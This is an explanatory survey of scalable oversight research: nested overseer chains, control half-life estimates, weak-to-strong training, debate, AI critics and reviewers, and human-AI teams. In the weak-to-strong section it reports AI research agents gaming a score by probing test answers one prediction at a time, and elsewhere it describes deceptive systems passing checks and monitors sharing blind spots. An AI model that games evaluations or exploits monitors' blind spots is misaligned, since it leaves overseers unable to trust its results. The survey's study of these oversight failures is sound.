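The rates in the table for a 400-point gap come from extending fitted lines beyond the data, because the strongest and weakest models that Engels and colleagues tested were only 274 points apart. They ran most of the experiments between February and April 2025, and nobody knows whether the slopes are the same for the much stronger models of late 2026. Chatbot Arena also rates only AI systems, so we can't use its ratings to measure how far an AI system is ahead of a human expert, and trials with human judges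 are better evidence about people.

A general rating may also be a poor guide to skill at supervision. People's votes in Chatbot Arena partly reflect which answers they like, as Engels and colleagues acknowledge. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested nine models as safety monitors on a task that a 20-line program can do perfectly. The models fell 30 to 49 percentage points short. The size of the shortfall had no detectable link to a model's general ability, although a sample of nine could reveal only a strong link. When the researchers told seven models what to compare, their average accuracy rose from 59 to 84 per cent. A monitor's instructions may matter as much as its intelligence, in which case some failures that look like a capability gap would be easy to fix.

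Another weakness of the chain calculation is that it treats every win as producing a trustworthy overseer for the next step. In most of these games, the overseer wins by noticing or containing a problem. Such a win is a good reason not to trust the system, but someone still has to build a trustworthy one before the chain can continue. A system might also pass with a small flaw that makes it a slightly worse overseer than its rating suggests, and such flaws could add up over several steps.

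Multiplying the chances also assumes that the steps are independent. Correlation between steps can help, because the chain works only if every step does. Six steps that each succeed 99.2 per cent of the time will all succeed 95 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 99.2 per cent of the time if they always succeed or fail together. Shared mistakes are harmful within a step, because an overseer with the same blind spots as the system it oversees can't see that system's faults.

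There is good evidence that AI models share blind spots. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) measured how often pairs of models make the same mistakes, after allowing for the agreement expected from their accuracy alone. The overlap grows as models become more capable. AI judges also gave higher marks to models that resembled them, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family judged a smaller Qwen model to be right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model 67 per cent, although the Llama model was more accurate on a version of the test with an answer key. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also found more shared errors among accurate models and among models from the same developer. This is a problem for nested oversight, because a company's obvious choice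 to oversee its next model is its previous one.

All these difficulties concern a system that works against its overseer. Engels and colleagues told their models to play that role, though one of them, Claude 3.5 Haiku, often refused to play Wargames. A real system might resist more, less or not at all. *The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies the opposite case, in which the AI system chooses at each moment whether to act alone or ask, and the human chooses whether to trust it or step in. In one simulation, the agent had to cross a grid that contained lava. The simulated human knew nothing about the goal and could only pick a random move that avoided the lava. The agent still learned when to ask, the human learned when to step in, and the agent reached its goal without touching the lava.

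So a very large gap in ability can be harmless if the AI system reliably asks for help at the right moments. But the human in this game can't override a system that decides not to ask, so the result depends on the system's willingness to be supervised, which is often what a supervisor most needs to find out.

### Training a strong system with a weak supervisor

Researchers at OpenAI had already asked a related question, which was whether a weak supervisor could train a stronger system instead of catching its mistakes. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a small model on correct answers and had it label new examples, with some errors. They then trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. Finally, they trained another copy of the large model on correct answers, to see how well it could do with perfect supervision. Their measure was the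 share of the difference that weak supervision recovered:

performance gap recovered = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

If the weak supervisor scores 60 per cent, the student it trained scores 70 and the ceiling is 80, the student has recovered half of the gap between the supervisor and the ceiling. A student that copied its supervisor, including its mistakes, would recover none of it.

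On a set of 22 language tasks, GPT-4 recovered about half of the gap when a model at the level of GPT-2 supervised it. It recovered nearly 80 per cent when the researchers also rewarded it for being confident in its own answers, even where they contradicted the weaker model's labels. Burns and colleagues think this works because the large model can already do the task, and the labels only have to indicate which task to do. But when the task was predicting which chatbot answers people would prefer, which is the closest to how companies train chatbots, the large model recovered only about 10 per cent.

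Burns and colleagues also tried a chain, in which models of intermediate size passed labels up to larger ones. It clearly helped on chess puzzles, but made little difference to the language tasks and none to the preference task. In chess, students recovered less as the gap to their supervisor grew, so several small steps worked better than one large one. A larger gap did not have this effect in the other settings, which left little for a chain to improve. The results agree with Engels and colleagues' model at least in showing that the value of a chain depends on the task.

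It is unclear how far these results apply to people supervising superhuman AI. GPT-4's training text included plenty of work by people who could do these tasks well, but nobody has written examples of superhuman work for a future system to learn from. Burns and colleagues also warn that human errors may be easier for future systems to imitate than GPT-2's errors were for GPT-4.

Later research has mostly clarified when the method works. Goel and colleagues report that students gain more when they and their supervisors make different mistakes, so the growing similarity of models is a problem here too. For a simplified mathematical case, *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) finds conditions in which a student beats its teacher only if the number of labelled examples falls within a limited range. More labels can therefore worsen the student's performance,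 presumably because it also learns the teacher's errors. *Trust Functions* (2026) notes that students with weak supervisors still do worse than those trained on correct answers, and that confident wrong labels do much more harm when the student meets unfamiliar kinds of examples.

In Anthropic's *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues spent seven days tuning four existing methods on a pair of small models and recovered 23 per cent of the gap. Nine AI agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem for five days, at a cost of about $18,000, and recovered 97 per cent. The agents' best method also worked on mathematics and coding tasks, but another promising one failed on coding. When the team tried one of the agents' leading ideas on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, the improvement was half a point, which was within the noise.

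The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. Some worked out the correct answers to test questions by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Nobody on the team had predicted this, but the team could detect it because they had the correct answers and understood the experiment. A supervisor of superhuman work would have no answer key and couldn't calculate how much of the gap a method had recovered.

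As of October 2026, *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reported no known documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods of this kind in production.

### When supervision counts as ineffective

Every method of supervision fails some of the time, so it makes sense to call supervision ineffective only when it fails more often than the stakes allow. An overseer who misses one in ten errors is good enough for checking translations of a restaurant menu, but not for checking drug doses.

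The failure rate also depends on how often the overseen system works against the overseer. In Engels and colleagues' games, it always does. If only one real system in 20 did so, an overseer that failed half the time would let through one such system for every 40 it oversaw. Estimates of the overseer's skill and of the system's trustworthiness are equally important, and researchers have little reliable evidence about either for systems more capable than people.

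If supervision has to succeed repeatedly, small risks accumulate. Engels and colleagues assume that each round of supervision has the same chance *p* of failing, that rounds happen at intervals of length *τ*, and that a single failure means permanent loss of control. The chance of still being in control then falls by half over a fixed period:

half-life of control = τ × ln(1/2) / ln(1 − p)

With a 5 per cent risk every six months, the half-life is about 6.8 years. Cutting the risk to 1 per cent extends it to 34 years, while a 5 per cent risk every month shortens it to just over a year. This simple formula shows how repeated risks add up, but it is not a forecast, because real risks would change as AI and oversight improved, and people could recover from some failures.

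Engels and colleagues call *p* the "Compton constant" when it refers to a superintelligent system escaping control. The name comes from an apocryphal story that the physicist Arthur Compton supported the first nuclear test only after estimating that the chance of igniting the atmosphere was below three in 100,000. They also cite American limits for other dangerous technologies, such as one serious core accident per 10,000 years of running a nuclear reactor. A 5 per cent risk every six months is almost 10 per cent a year, or nearly a thousand times that limit. The 95 per cent chain would therefore be far too risky for a system whose escape would be a catastrophe.

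If rounds take place every six months, keeping control for ten years with 99 per cent probability requires a failure rate of about one in 2,000 per round. A single overseer would need a task rating about 1,300 Elo points above the system's to achieve this. Each further tenfold cut in the failure rate requires another 400 points.

The same formula gives the largest general gap one overseer can cover at a given failure rate. The table assumes both slopes are 1. "None" means the overseer would have to be generally more able than the system it supervises.

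| Tolerable failure rate | Largest gap with a head start of 1,000 | Largest gap with a head start of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 1,000 | 200 |
| 1 in 10 | about 620 | none |
| 1 in 100 | about 200 | none |
| 1 in 1,000 | none | none |

A chain of overseers can supervise across a larger gap when people accept some failures, but it does little to make supervision extremely reliable. With a head start of 1,000 points, a chain of 12 overseers would raise the limit from 620 points to about 2,100 if one failure in ten is acceptable. If only one failure in 100 is acceptable, a chain doesn't raise the limit at all, because even tiny steps would each fail about once in 300 attempts.

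The gap in points at which supervision stops working therefore depends on the task's head start and slopes, on whether either side has reached its ceiling, and on how much failure people can accept. A company could reasonably let an AI system far more capable than its staff write marketing copy while refusing to let a much weaker one run a power station.

One way to apply this definition is to choose an acceptable failure rate, then make the system more cautious until it meets that target. In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026), several weaker overseers score each action a stronger AI system proposes and compare it with a safe default, such as doing nothing. The more the scores differ from the default's, the larger the penalty on the action. The method raises the penalty's weight after each failure and lowers it after each safe action. With a target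 of one failure in 50, a failure raises the weight 49 times as much as a safe action lowers it, so the increases and decreases cancel out when the system fails at the target rate.

In a test on programming tasks, weaker overseers kept a stronger, deliberately hostile model's failure rate close to the chosen level. The method is attractive for large capability gaps because the overseers didn't need to understand everything the stronger model could do. But it needs a safe default, and someone has to notice each failure soon after it happens. It also uses failures to find the right level of caution, so it can control how often an AI system breaks a program, but it can't be used this way for a system whose first serious failure would be permanent.

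## Using AI to help people judge stronger AI

A person who can't follow everything a stronger AI system does may still be able to judge its work with help from another AI system, or even from the same one. The helping system could list possible mistakes, argue for the opposite answer, or break the work into pieces small enough to check. Researchers have studied all three methods for years. But the person can't fully check the helping system either, so each method needs some reason to expect that true help will prevail over false help.

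Any such method also has to beat simply believing the AI, which takes very little effort. In many earlier trials, the AI adviser argued for the wrong answer half the time, so believing it was no better than guessing. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) instead told people that the AI was usually but not always right, which is closer to how people encounter AI at work.

### What people do with an AI that is usually right

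In the first experiment, 192 paid online participants each answered four two-choice questions, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, a constructed language. They guessed, questioned GPT-3.5 about the problem, and answered again. GPT-3.5's answer was right for exactly three of each person's four questions. Participants' accuracy rose from about 55 to 71 per cent, but they would have scored 75 per cent by copying GPT-3.5.

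GPT-3.5's own answer was wrong 192 times, and participants still got 72 of those questions right. But they also abandoned its answer on roughly 100 of the 576 questions where it was right. Some of the 72 were luck, since in 20 cases GPT-3.5 supported the right answer when participants talked to it. In 40 cases they did something closer to checking, either catching GPT-3.5 contradicting itself or piecing the answer together from its replies to several questions. Such checking works only when a system's mistakes are inconsistent with the other things it tells people.

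The second experiment gave people more time and better pay. Over several weeks, 106 British freelancers answered 48 questions on much the same subjects. For each question, they read an answer from GPT-4, which was right 75 per cent of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Those who had no further help averaged 74 per cent. Ten other people, who searched the web without seeing an AI answer, averaged 73 per cent. Combining the AI's answer with research was therefore about as accurate as using either alone.

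Recchia and colleagues attribute this to *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and favour evidence for what one already believes. Research made participants more confident in the AI's answer even when it was wrong, despite the $15 they earned for each correct answer. A wrong answer usually contains several true statements, and someone who confirms two of them may come to trust a conclusion that depends on a false one. Seeing the AI's answer also seems to have pulled participants' scores towards the AI's own. Of the ten people who worked without it, two scored 90 and 88 per cent, higher than any of the 106 who saw it, and two others did worse than almost everybody, though ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion.

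Earlier results were more encouraging. Samuel Bowman and colleagues, in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (2022), found that people who chatted with an unreliable AI model outperformed both the model and people working alone. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people who talked with the model for more than one turn were less likely to answer the factual exam questions correctly. They suspect that much of the gain came from people relying on their own answer when they knew it and deferring to the model when they didn't.

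Someone who is certain of a fifth of the answers and defers on the rest to a model that is right 65 per cent of the time will score 72 per cent. That is higher than either would score alone, even though nobody has checked the model's answers. With a model that is right 95 per cent of the time, the same strategy scores 96 per cent, so the advantage over the model alone shrinks from seven percentage points to one as the model improves.

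### Critiques of an answer

A critique narrows what a person has to judge. A doctor might never notice that 2.5 milligrams has become 25 on page 30 of a treatment plan, but she can confirm the error in seconds once an AI critic points to the line. This works only if the critic finds and reports the error, and if she can tell real errors from invented ones. She also needs to know roughly how often the critic misses errors, because otherwise she can't conclude much when it reports none.

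*Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), by William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI, tested whether AI-written critiques help people find flaws in summaries. People who read the critiques found about 50% more flaws than those who didn't. However, the models could sometimes recognise a poor answer without producing a critique that explained what was wrong with it.

In 2024 OpenAI trained a model to criticise code. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, by Nat McAleese and colleagues, reports that the model caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also invented some. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones, so the human judges clearly added something. But these reviewers were programmers looking at code they could have written themselves, and the method is supposed to work for people who couldn't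 have written the code they are judging.

Finding a fault isn't always easier than doing the task. Recchia and colleagues cite work from 2025 in which language models often failed to refute subtly wrong solutions to programming problems they could solve from scratch.

### Debate before a human judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a safety method in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). Two AI systems argue for opposite answers, each attacking the weakest point in the other's case, until the dispute narrows to a claim that a human judge can check. For example, a debate about whether a bridge will hold might narrow to whether one figure for the strength of steel comes from the right table, so the judge would only have to check the table.

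Board games show why debate could work even when the debaters are far more capable than the judge. To confirm that White can force a win, a judge working alone would have to examine every reply Black could make, every answer to each reply, and so on. In a debate, Black's advocate chooses the best reply at each turn, so the judge follows a single line of play. Irving and colleagues proved a general version of this result. A judge who can only check a proof of manageable length can settle problems in the class NP, but with two perfect debaters the same judge can settle problems in PSPACE, which is almost certainly much larger.

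The proof fails if the honest debater can't find the flaw in an argument, and real debaters sometimes can't. Beth Barnes and Christiano ran practice debates between people and described the problem in 2020. A dishonest debater can build an argument of a hundred plausible steps, one of which is wrong. The honest debater may be sure that the conclusion is false but not know which step to attack. If she picks one at random, the judge will almost always find that it holds. Debate also needs a judge who decides based on the arguments rather than how well the debaters speak.

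The first trials of debate, by Alicia Parrish and colleagues in 2022, found that short debates didn't help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. Later trials had better results. In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023), Julian Michael and colleagues had human debaters argue about stories that the judges couldn't read. Judges chose the right answer 84 per cent of the time after a debate, compared with 74 per cent after talking to a single adviser, who argued for the wrong answer half the time. When Akbir Khan and colleagues used AI debaters in 2024, human judges were right 88 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for judges who had neither the story nor a debate. Making the debaters more persuasive, for example by picking the most convincing of several drafts of each argument, made the judges more accurate.

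These judges lacked information, though, not necessarily ability. They could have answered most of the questions by reading the story, and the debaters could show them verified quotations from it. A person judging superhuman research might have the entire paper and still not understand it. Recchia and colleagues raise a related doubt about Engels and colleagues' scaling study, suggesting that better judges in its debate game may simply have known more of the answers.

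In a small debate within Recchia's first experiment, half the participants read GPT-3.5's arguments for both answers before questioning it. They scored 73 per cent and the others 69, a difference too small to be reliable. But the participants who read the arguments did significantly better on the questions GPT-3.5 had got wrong, which matter most for supervision. As of 2025, the team knew of no published trial in which such a method beat simply showing human judges a modern frontier model's own best answer.

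### Advisers who may change their minds

*Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that the adversarial format is part of the problem because it rewards debaters for winning. In the paper's alternative, two AI advisers start with different answers but share the aim of finding the right one. On each turn, both identify the *crux*, the premise or step on which the disagreement depends. Each then revises its confidence, keeps its answer or adopts the other's, and writes a new argument. They stop when they agree or run out of turns, and a weaker judge then reads the exchange and decides.

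If the judge normally accepts an answer that both advisers support, then:

judge's accuracy ≈ chance that both settle on the right answer + (chance that they still disagree × chance that the judge then picks correctly)

Suppose two advisers agree on the right answer 60 per cent of the time, agree on the wrong one 25 per cent of the time, and still disagree in the other 15 per cent. A judge who guesses when they disagree will be right 67.5 per cent of the time overall, and one who picks correctly in 80 per cent of disagreements will be right 72 per cent of the time. In an ordinary debate, where neither adviser may concede, the same two judges would be right 50 and 80 per cent of the time.

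The new method therefore helps a weak judge by making the outcome depend less on her. Jiang and colleagues prove versions of both results, and their experiments on three sets of expert-level questions are consistent with them. Judges were right 62.1 per cent of the time with the new method and 49.2 per cent with debate, which is about the same as guessing between two answers. The judges were weaker AI models, so it is not yet known whether people would do as well.

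All this assumes that the advisers are reasonably honest and that their confidence matches their accuracy. Jiang and colleagues think a dishonest adviser would be about equally damaging in either format. That seems too favorable to their own format, because two advisers who agree on a falsehood leave the judge with no dispute to look into, whereas a debate always includes an opponent with a reason to object.

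### Splitting a task into parts

The remaining approach is to break a task down until each piece is within a person's ability. OpenAI tried this on whole novels in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu and colleagues, 2021). A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, and continued until one summary covered the whole book. People could judge any step by comparing a page or two of text with its summary, without reading the novel.

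Checking a task in parts leads to the right verdict only if the parts add up to the whole, and the method often fails there. A remark in chapter 2 of a novel may look trivial until chapter 30. The model leaves it out of the summary of chapter 2, a person who has read only that chapter approves, and every summary built on that one then misses the point of the plot, even if it is faithful to the text it summarises. A contract can have the same problem if each clause is fine alone but two of them together let the other side get out of the deal. The person's mistakes also have to be unpredictable. A reviewer may catch 95 per cent of faults overall but miss nearly all faults of one type, and a dishonest system would produce faults of that type.

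Recchia's second experiment comes closest to a recent human trial. Half the freelancers received a list of smaller questions, written by GPT-4 and meant to help them check its answer. For a translation into Lojban, for example, one suggestion was to look up the exact meanings of the two verbs that differed between the options. Freelancers with the lists scored 73 per cent, and those without scored 74. The lists measurably lowered scores among the first 67 participants, but not among the 39 in a second wave, who received a bonus for correct answers.

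The questions may have been the weak point. Experts thought that only about 40 per cent of them would send a non-expert's research in a useful direction. A person who needs AI to split up a task usually can't tell whether the AI has split it well. The team also tried the process without people. An AI model broke each answer into single facts, a program checked these against web searches, and the model then gave a verdict. This did no better than asking a model the question directly.

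### AI reviewers that find more errors than people

AI has become much better at finding faults by itself. *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* tested models on 83 published papers containing 91 errors serious enough to need a correction or retraction, and no model found more than about 21 per cent of them. *Evaluating the Ability of Large Language Models to Identify Adherence to CONSORT* tested models on clinical trial reports in November 2025 and concluded that the models couldn't reliably detect omissions or flawed methods.

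Less than a year later, a team led by Ruslan Rust of the University of Southern California reported nearly the opposite. Their preprint, *Large language models detect methodological errors that human peer review misses in clinical trials* (2026), repeats a well-known test of human reviewers published in 2008. In the original test, the medical journal *BMJ* sent its reviewers three trial reports in which researchers had planted nine major and five minor errors. Reviewers found on average between 2.6 and 3 of the nine major errors, according to *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on the failings of peer review.

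Rust's team gave the same reports to 15 AI models. The Polish technology site Geekweek reports that the best, Claude Opus 5.5, found 96 per cent of the errors, compared with 27 per cent for the 607 people. The weakest model found more than half. Since the models might have memorised the old reports, the team also planted errors in reports of 58 trials published in 2026, and the best model found 99 per cent of them.

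The team acknowledges that the comparison is unfair to the human reviewers. Nobody had asked them to list every error, and a reviewer who finds one fatal flaw can reject the paper and stop reading. An AI model will keep looking, as Nihar Shah, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University, pointed out. The models were also trained on modern standards for reporting trials, some of which were not yet in common use in 2008. All the planted errors were of 14 known types, in a kind of paper that follows a strict template, so the 96 per cent is weak evidence of how well a model would find an unusual mistake in an unusual study. Two AI models graded the reviews against a fixed answer key, according to N + 1, a Russian science magazine. Both graders come from Anthropic, which also makes the winning model, although the answer key limits the room for favouritism.

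False alarms are another difficulty. Models reported faults in 14 to 29 per cent of cases where nobody had planted any. Suppose one case in ten contains a serious error, and the AI catches 96 per cent of errors but raises a false alarm in 20 per cent of sound cases. In 1,000 cases it would raise 96 true alarms and 180 false ones, and someone would still have to tell them apart. The real false-alarm rate may be lower, because some alarms on unaltered papers, including papers in leading medical journals, concerned genuine weaknesses such as conclusions that went beyond the results.

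*AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* (King and Worthington, 2026) compares 134 expert reviews of 124 draft papers with reviews by Claude Opus 4.8. To make the human side as strong as possible, King and Worthington took the human reviews from a service they run at Harvard, which pays carefully chosen experts to review drafts. Of the authors surveyed, 88 per cent rated their review as high or very high quality. GPT-5.5, acting as judge, preferred the AI review overall in every pair. The AI reviews cited no invented sources and made about a third as many incorrect claims as the human reviews.

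They also asked three former editors of leading journals to rank ten of the pairs. The editors preferred the AI review 87 per cent of the time, according to Times Higher Education. If each editor ranked all ten, that is 26 judgments out of 30. The result is striking, but ten papers are a small sample, and King and Worthington didn't measure whether the reviews that editors preferred improved the papers more.

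Other comparisons are less one-sided. At Carnegie Mellon University, expert scientists judged reviews point by point, and GPT-5.2 equalled or beat the best human reviewer on 48.6 per cent of papers. King and Worthington themselves cite a study of 119 articles in which human reviewers raised more detailed and varied points than ChatGPT. The studies used different tests and models of different ages, so some of the disagreement is probably due to improvements in the models.

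Musgrave, in *The Machine Starts*, calls the Harvard paper provocative but overclaimed. He also had Claude Opus 5.5 review the paper, and reports that its review confirmed and extended his own. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, accepts that AI can do a reviewer's job of improving papers, but thinks that deciding what to publish still requires an editor who is accountable for the decision.

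### Shared mistakes and persuasive ones

If AI finds more errors than people do, the obvious next step is to have AI systems check one another. The main objection is that they tend to make the same mistakes. Goel and colleagues found that this happens more as models improve. Suppose an AI system is wrong 5 per cent of the time and an unrelated checker catches 90 per cent of its errors. Undetected errors then make up 0.5 per cent of all answers. If the checker would make 30 per cent of the system's mistakes too, and so misses them, but still catches 90 per cent of the rest, the figure rises to almost 1.9 per cent. Improving the checker so that it catches 99 per cent of the rest would only lower the figure to about 1.5 per cent.

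A mediocre checker with different blind spots can be more useful than an excellent one with the same blind spots. King and Worthington chose a judge from a different company for this reason. That helps, but models from different developers also share errors. Science News' *AI tools meant to vet science are surprisingly easy to fool* reports that AI reviewers' feedback varies little and that authors can trick them into raising a paper's score. If a field sent every paper to the same few models, it would miss the same things every time.

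People have different blind spots from AI, but they're also open to persuasion. In June 2026, Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. The risk is greatest for a judge who hears only one adviser. The result doesn't show that debate fails, because in a debate the other side is just as persuasive, and Khan's judges benefited from more persuasive debaters. But hearing both sides won't help much if a skilled speaker can make a false claim sound as good as a true one.

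Expertise may offer less protection against bad AI advice than one would hope. Hudes's *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?* describes a 2026 preprint in which 225 physicians read written cases from neurological intensive care, with AI advice attached. When the researchers steered the advice towards a harmful choice, the physicians made a harmful decision 49.4 per cent of the time, compared with 2.0 per cent without this steering. Only two physicians detected the manipulation. Written cases lack a patient and colleagues who might raise the alarm. Even so, the physicians were checking advice in their own profession, from an AI without superhuman ability.

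### When AI does the safety research

AI has also begun to do research on oversight. The nine agents that worked on weak-to-strong training at Anthropic were automated alignment researchers, and Anthropic's team caught some of them cheating because it had the correct answers.

If the question had been whether a new method would keep a superhuman system honest, people would have had to judge the agents' reasoning instead, facing every problem described above with higher stakes. An AI system with a hidden flaw might also overlook that flaw when designing an oversight method, and so produce a method that fails to detect it, without any intention to deceive.

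People can partly get around this by testing an oversight method on cases where they know the truth. They can train a model to have a particular fault, give it to AI researchers who don't know what the fault is, and see whether their method finds it. Running this test takes far less ability than designing the method. But passing it shows only that the method finds the kinds of faults people thought to plant, and a model that could tell a test from real use might behave differently in each.

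### The point at which the human judge adds nothing

Recchia's first experiment suggests a simple way to calculate this. Let *a* be the share of questions the AI gets right, *f* the share of its wrong answers that the judge fixes, and *s* the share of its right answers that the judge spoils. The judge raises overall accuracy only if:

f × (1 − a) > s × a

The participants fixed about 38 per cent of the AI's wrong answers and spoiled about 18 per cent of its right ones. At those rates, they would have improved on the AI only if it had been right less than about 68 per cent of the time, but it was right 75 per cent of the time. The table shows how good a judge has to be as the AI improves, assuming she fixes half of its errors.

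| AI's accuracy | Largest share of right answers she can spoil before she does more harm than good |
|---|---|
| 75% | 17% |
| 90% | 5.6% |
| 99% | 0.5% |
| 99.9% | 0.05% |

A judge who catches half the errors of a 99.9 per cent accurate system will improve on its accuracy only if they wrongly overrule fewer than about one in 2,000 of its correct answers. Few people could do that on questions they can't answer themselves, and there is no sign in the trials so far that critiques, debates or lists of smaller questions would enable them to.

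However, the formula counts all mistakes equally. Suppose the judge can only delay actions, and letting a bad one through does 100 times as much harm as delaying a good one. If the system is right 99 per cent of the time, a judge who catches half of its bad actions is worth having even if she also delays half of its good ones. A human veto is therefore worth keeping for irreversible decisions long after AI has become too reliable for a veto to help with routine ones.

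The formula also assumes that an AI's past accuracy predicts whether its next answer will be right. A deceptive system could correctly answer every question its supervisors were able to check, then give a wrong answer to the one that mattered. Its record would give them a reason to remove the human judge just before she was needed. On some questions, the AI's accuracy can't be defined without a particular person, because the right answer depends on what that person wants. For example, an AI can at best predict whether a patient would rather have two more years of life or one year at home without treatment.

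## Whether people working with AI can outperform AI alone

Besides overruling an AI system's finished answers, a person can choose the question, supply facts the AI doesn't have, and do the parts of a task it does badly. Narayanan, the Princeton computer scientist, thinks such contributions can keep people who use AI ahead of AI working alone for the foreseeable future. If he's right, people could keep matching AI, which is a more hopeful prospect than most other responses to the mid-2030s claim offer.

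### Narayanan's argument

In a keynote published by AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan concludes that learning and tools limit human performance far more than biology does in the vast majority of tasks. He imagines a visitor from the ancient world, to whom modern people would seem superintelligent because they have learned more and have far better tools, although their brains are no better. AI is one of those tools, so better AI also makes people more capable. People using AI are therefore competing with AI acting alone, and they don't need implants or genetic changes to do so.

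The visitor example is weaker evidence than it looks, because it compares two people with the same kind of brain. It shows how much learning and tools can add to a human brain, but it doesn't rule out that a different kind of mind with the same learning and tools could do much better. AI systems have learned from a large share of what people have written, and they can use most of the software people use.

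Narayanan also argues that many tasks have a limit on how well anyone or anything can do them. No intelligence could forecast the weather precisely a year ahead, because tiny errors in the starting measurements grow until they make the forecast useless. He thinks a surprising number of tasks have limits like this and that people are already close to them, so even a superintelligence would have little room to do better. But it's hard to tell where a limit is before reaching it. Chess grandmasters of the 1970s might have thought they were near the limit of their game, but computers now play far better than the best of them did.

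For the argument to hold, a person must contribute something the AI can't get for itself and know when her contribution is better than the AI's. The contribution must also be worth the delay, since AI working alone isn't held up while a person reads. Narayanan's main candidates are judgment and creativity. He suggests that people think creatively by building ideas from a few simple elements, and that they come to understand a problem better while working on it, for instance by sleeping on it. A small working memory may even help, by forcing people to represent things compactly. He calls these hypotheses that need testing. If they're right, AI in 2026 has a weakness that may or may not last until 2035.

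Performance aside, he considers a future in which AI owns and runs companies dystopian even if the AI behaves well, and he wants policy to prevent it. A law could keep people in charge of companies however well AI could run them, but their position would then depend on the law rather than on their performance.

### When a person's corrections help

A reviewer improves on an AI only if she corrects more of its answers than she spoils. An AI that is 95 per cent accurate gives 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the share of its wrong answers that she corrects must be more than 19 times the share of its right answers that she spoils. At 99 per cent accuracy, it must be more than 99 times.

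As an AI becomes more accurate, a person checking its answers will find it harder to improve the results overall, because there are fewer errors to fix and more right answers to spoil. She will probably also correct a smaller share of the errors, since those that remain are likely to be difficult. She can spoil fewer right answers by objecting less often, but she has to object sometimes to improve on the AI's results.

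She doesn't have to be better than the AI in general, though. Suppose an AI system answers 1,000 questions with 99 per cent accuracy, and all ten of its errors are among 20 questions about a client she has known for years. The AI is right on only half of those 20, so the ratio she has to beat there is only 1. If she answers them herself, gets 18 right and leaves the other 980 to the AI, accuracy rises from 99 to 99.8 per cent. Narayanan's argument applies to any job where the person is more accurate than the AI on some questions, as long as the person knows which ones.

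### What the experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The table gives the average differences as *Hedges' g*, which measures a difference in standard deviations. A *g* of 0.5 puts the average result of one group at about the 69th percentile of the other.

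| Performance of people with AI | Average difference (g) |
|---|---|
| Compared with people alone | +0.64 |
| Compared with whichever was better, people or AI | −0.23 |
| The same, where people alone beat AI alone | +0.46 |
| The same, where AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 |
| The same, for choosing between fixed options | −0.27 |
| The same, for creating something, such as a text or image | +0.19, not reliably different from zero |

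People usually did better with AI than alone, but when the AI was better than they were, working together usually produced worse results than the AI alone. In one of the experiments, people did two tasks with an AI system that was right 73 per cent of the time on both. When identifying birds, people scored 81 per cent alone and 90 per cent with the AI. When spotting fake hotel reviews, they scored 55 per cent alone and 69 per cent with the AI, which was still below the AI's own score. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust themselves.

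Most of those systems weren't generative AI. In October 2026, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone published an update in *AutoAnalysis* that covers only generative AI and draws on an almost entirely different set of experiments. AI agents did the searching, reading and data extraction, and the three researchers spot-checked 30 papers at each stage. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people with AI beat people alone by 0.53, but fell short of whichever did better alone, people or AI, by 0.35 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.18 to 0.52).

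That second figure rests on only 171 comparisons, because fewer than one in ten experiments measured AI alone in a way the analysis could use. Results also vary widely between experiments, so the average is a poor guide to any particular job. The benchmark is slightly too high, since the better of two noisy scores tends to be one that was lucky. Still, the two reviews agree, and a newer generation of AI hasn't turned the average loss into a gain.

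Narayanan could fairly reply that most of these experiments tested the wrong kind of partnership. In more than 95 per cent of the systems in the 2024 review, the AI gave its input and the person made the final decision. In that arrangement, the ratio to beat keeps rising as AI improves. Only three experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of the task in advance. In the 2026 update, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where the two divided the work, compared with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. This is a correlation, and the experiments that divided the work may have differed in other ways.

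Physicians benefited more from GPT-4 in one trial than in another, but in neither did physicians using it measurably outperform GPT-4 alone. In 2024 Ethan Goh of Stanford and colleagues had 50 physicians diagnose written cases. Those who could use GPT-4 scored 76 per cent and those who couldn't scored 74, while GPT-4 alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. In a 2025 trial by much the same team, 92 physicians decided how to treat patients. Those with GPT-4 did better than those without it and about as well as GPT-4 alone.

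GPT-4 is old, and many of the other models in the 2026 update must be out of date too, because it includes only peer-reviewed papers, which appear long after the experiments. The more recent evidence is indirect. Agents made no progress on two unpublished research questions, and in METR's contest to train a small model faster, human work gave better value than agents on all but small budgets. Neither study compared people working with AI to AI alone, but both suggest that in late 2026 people can still contribute to open-ended research.

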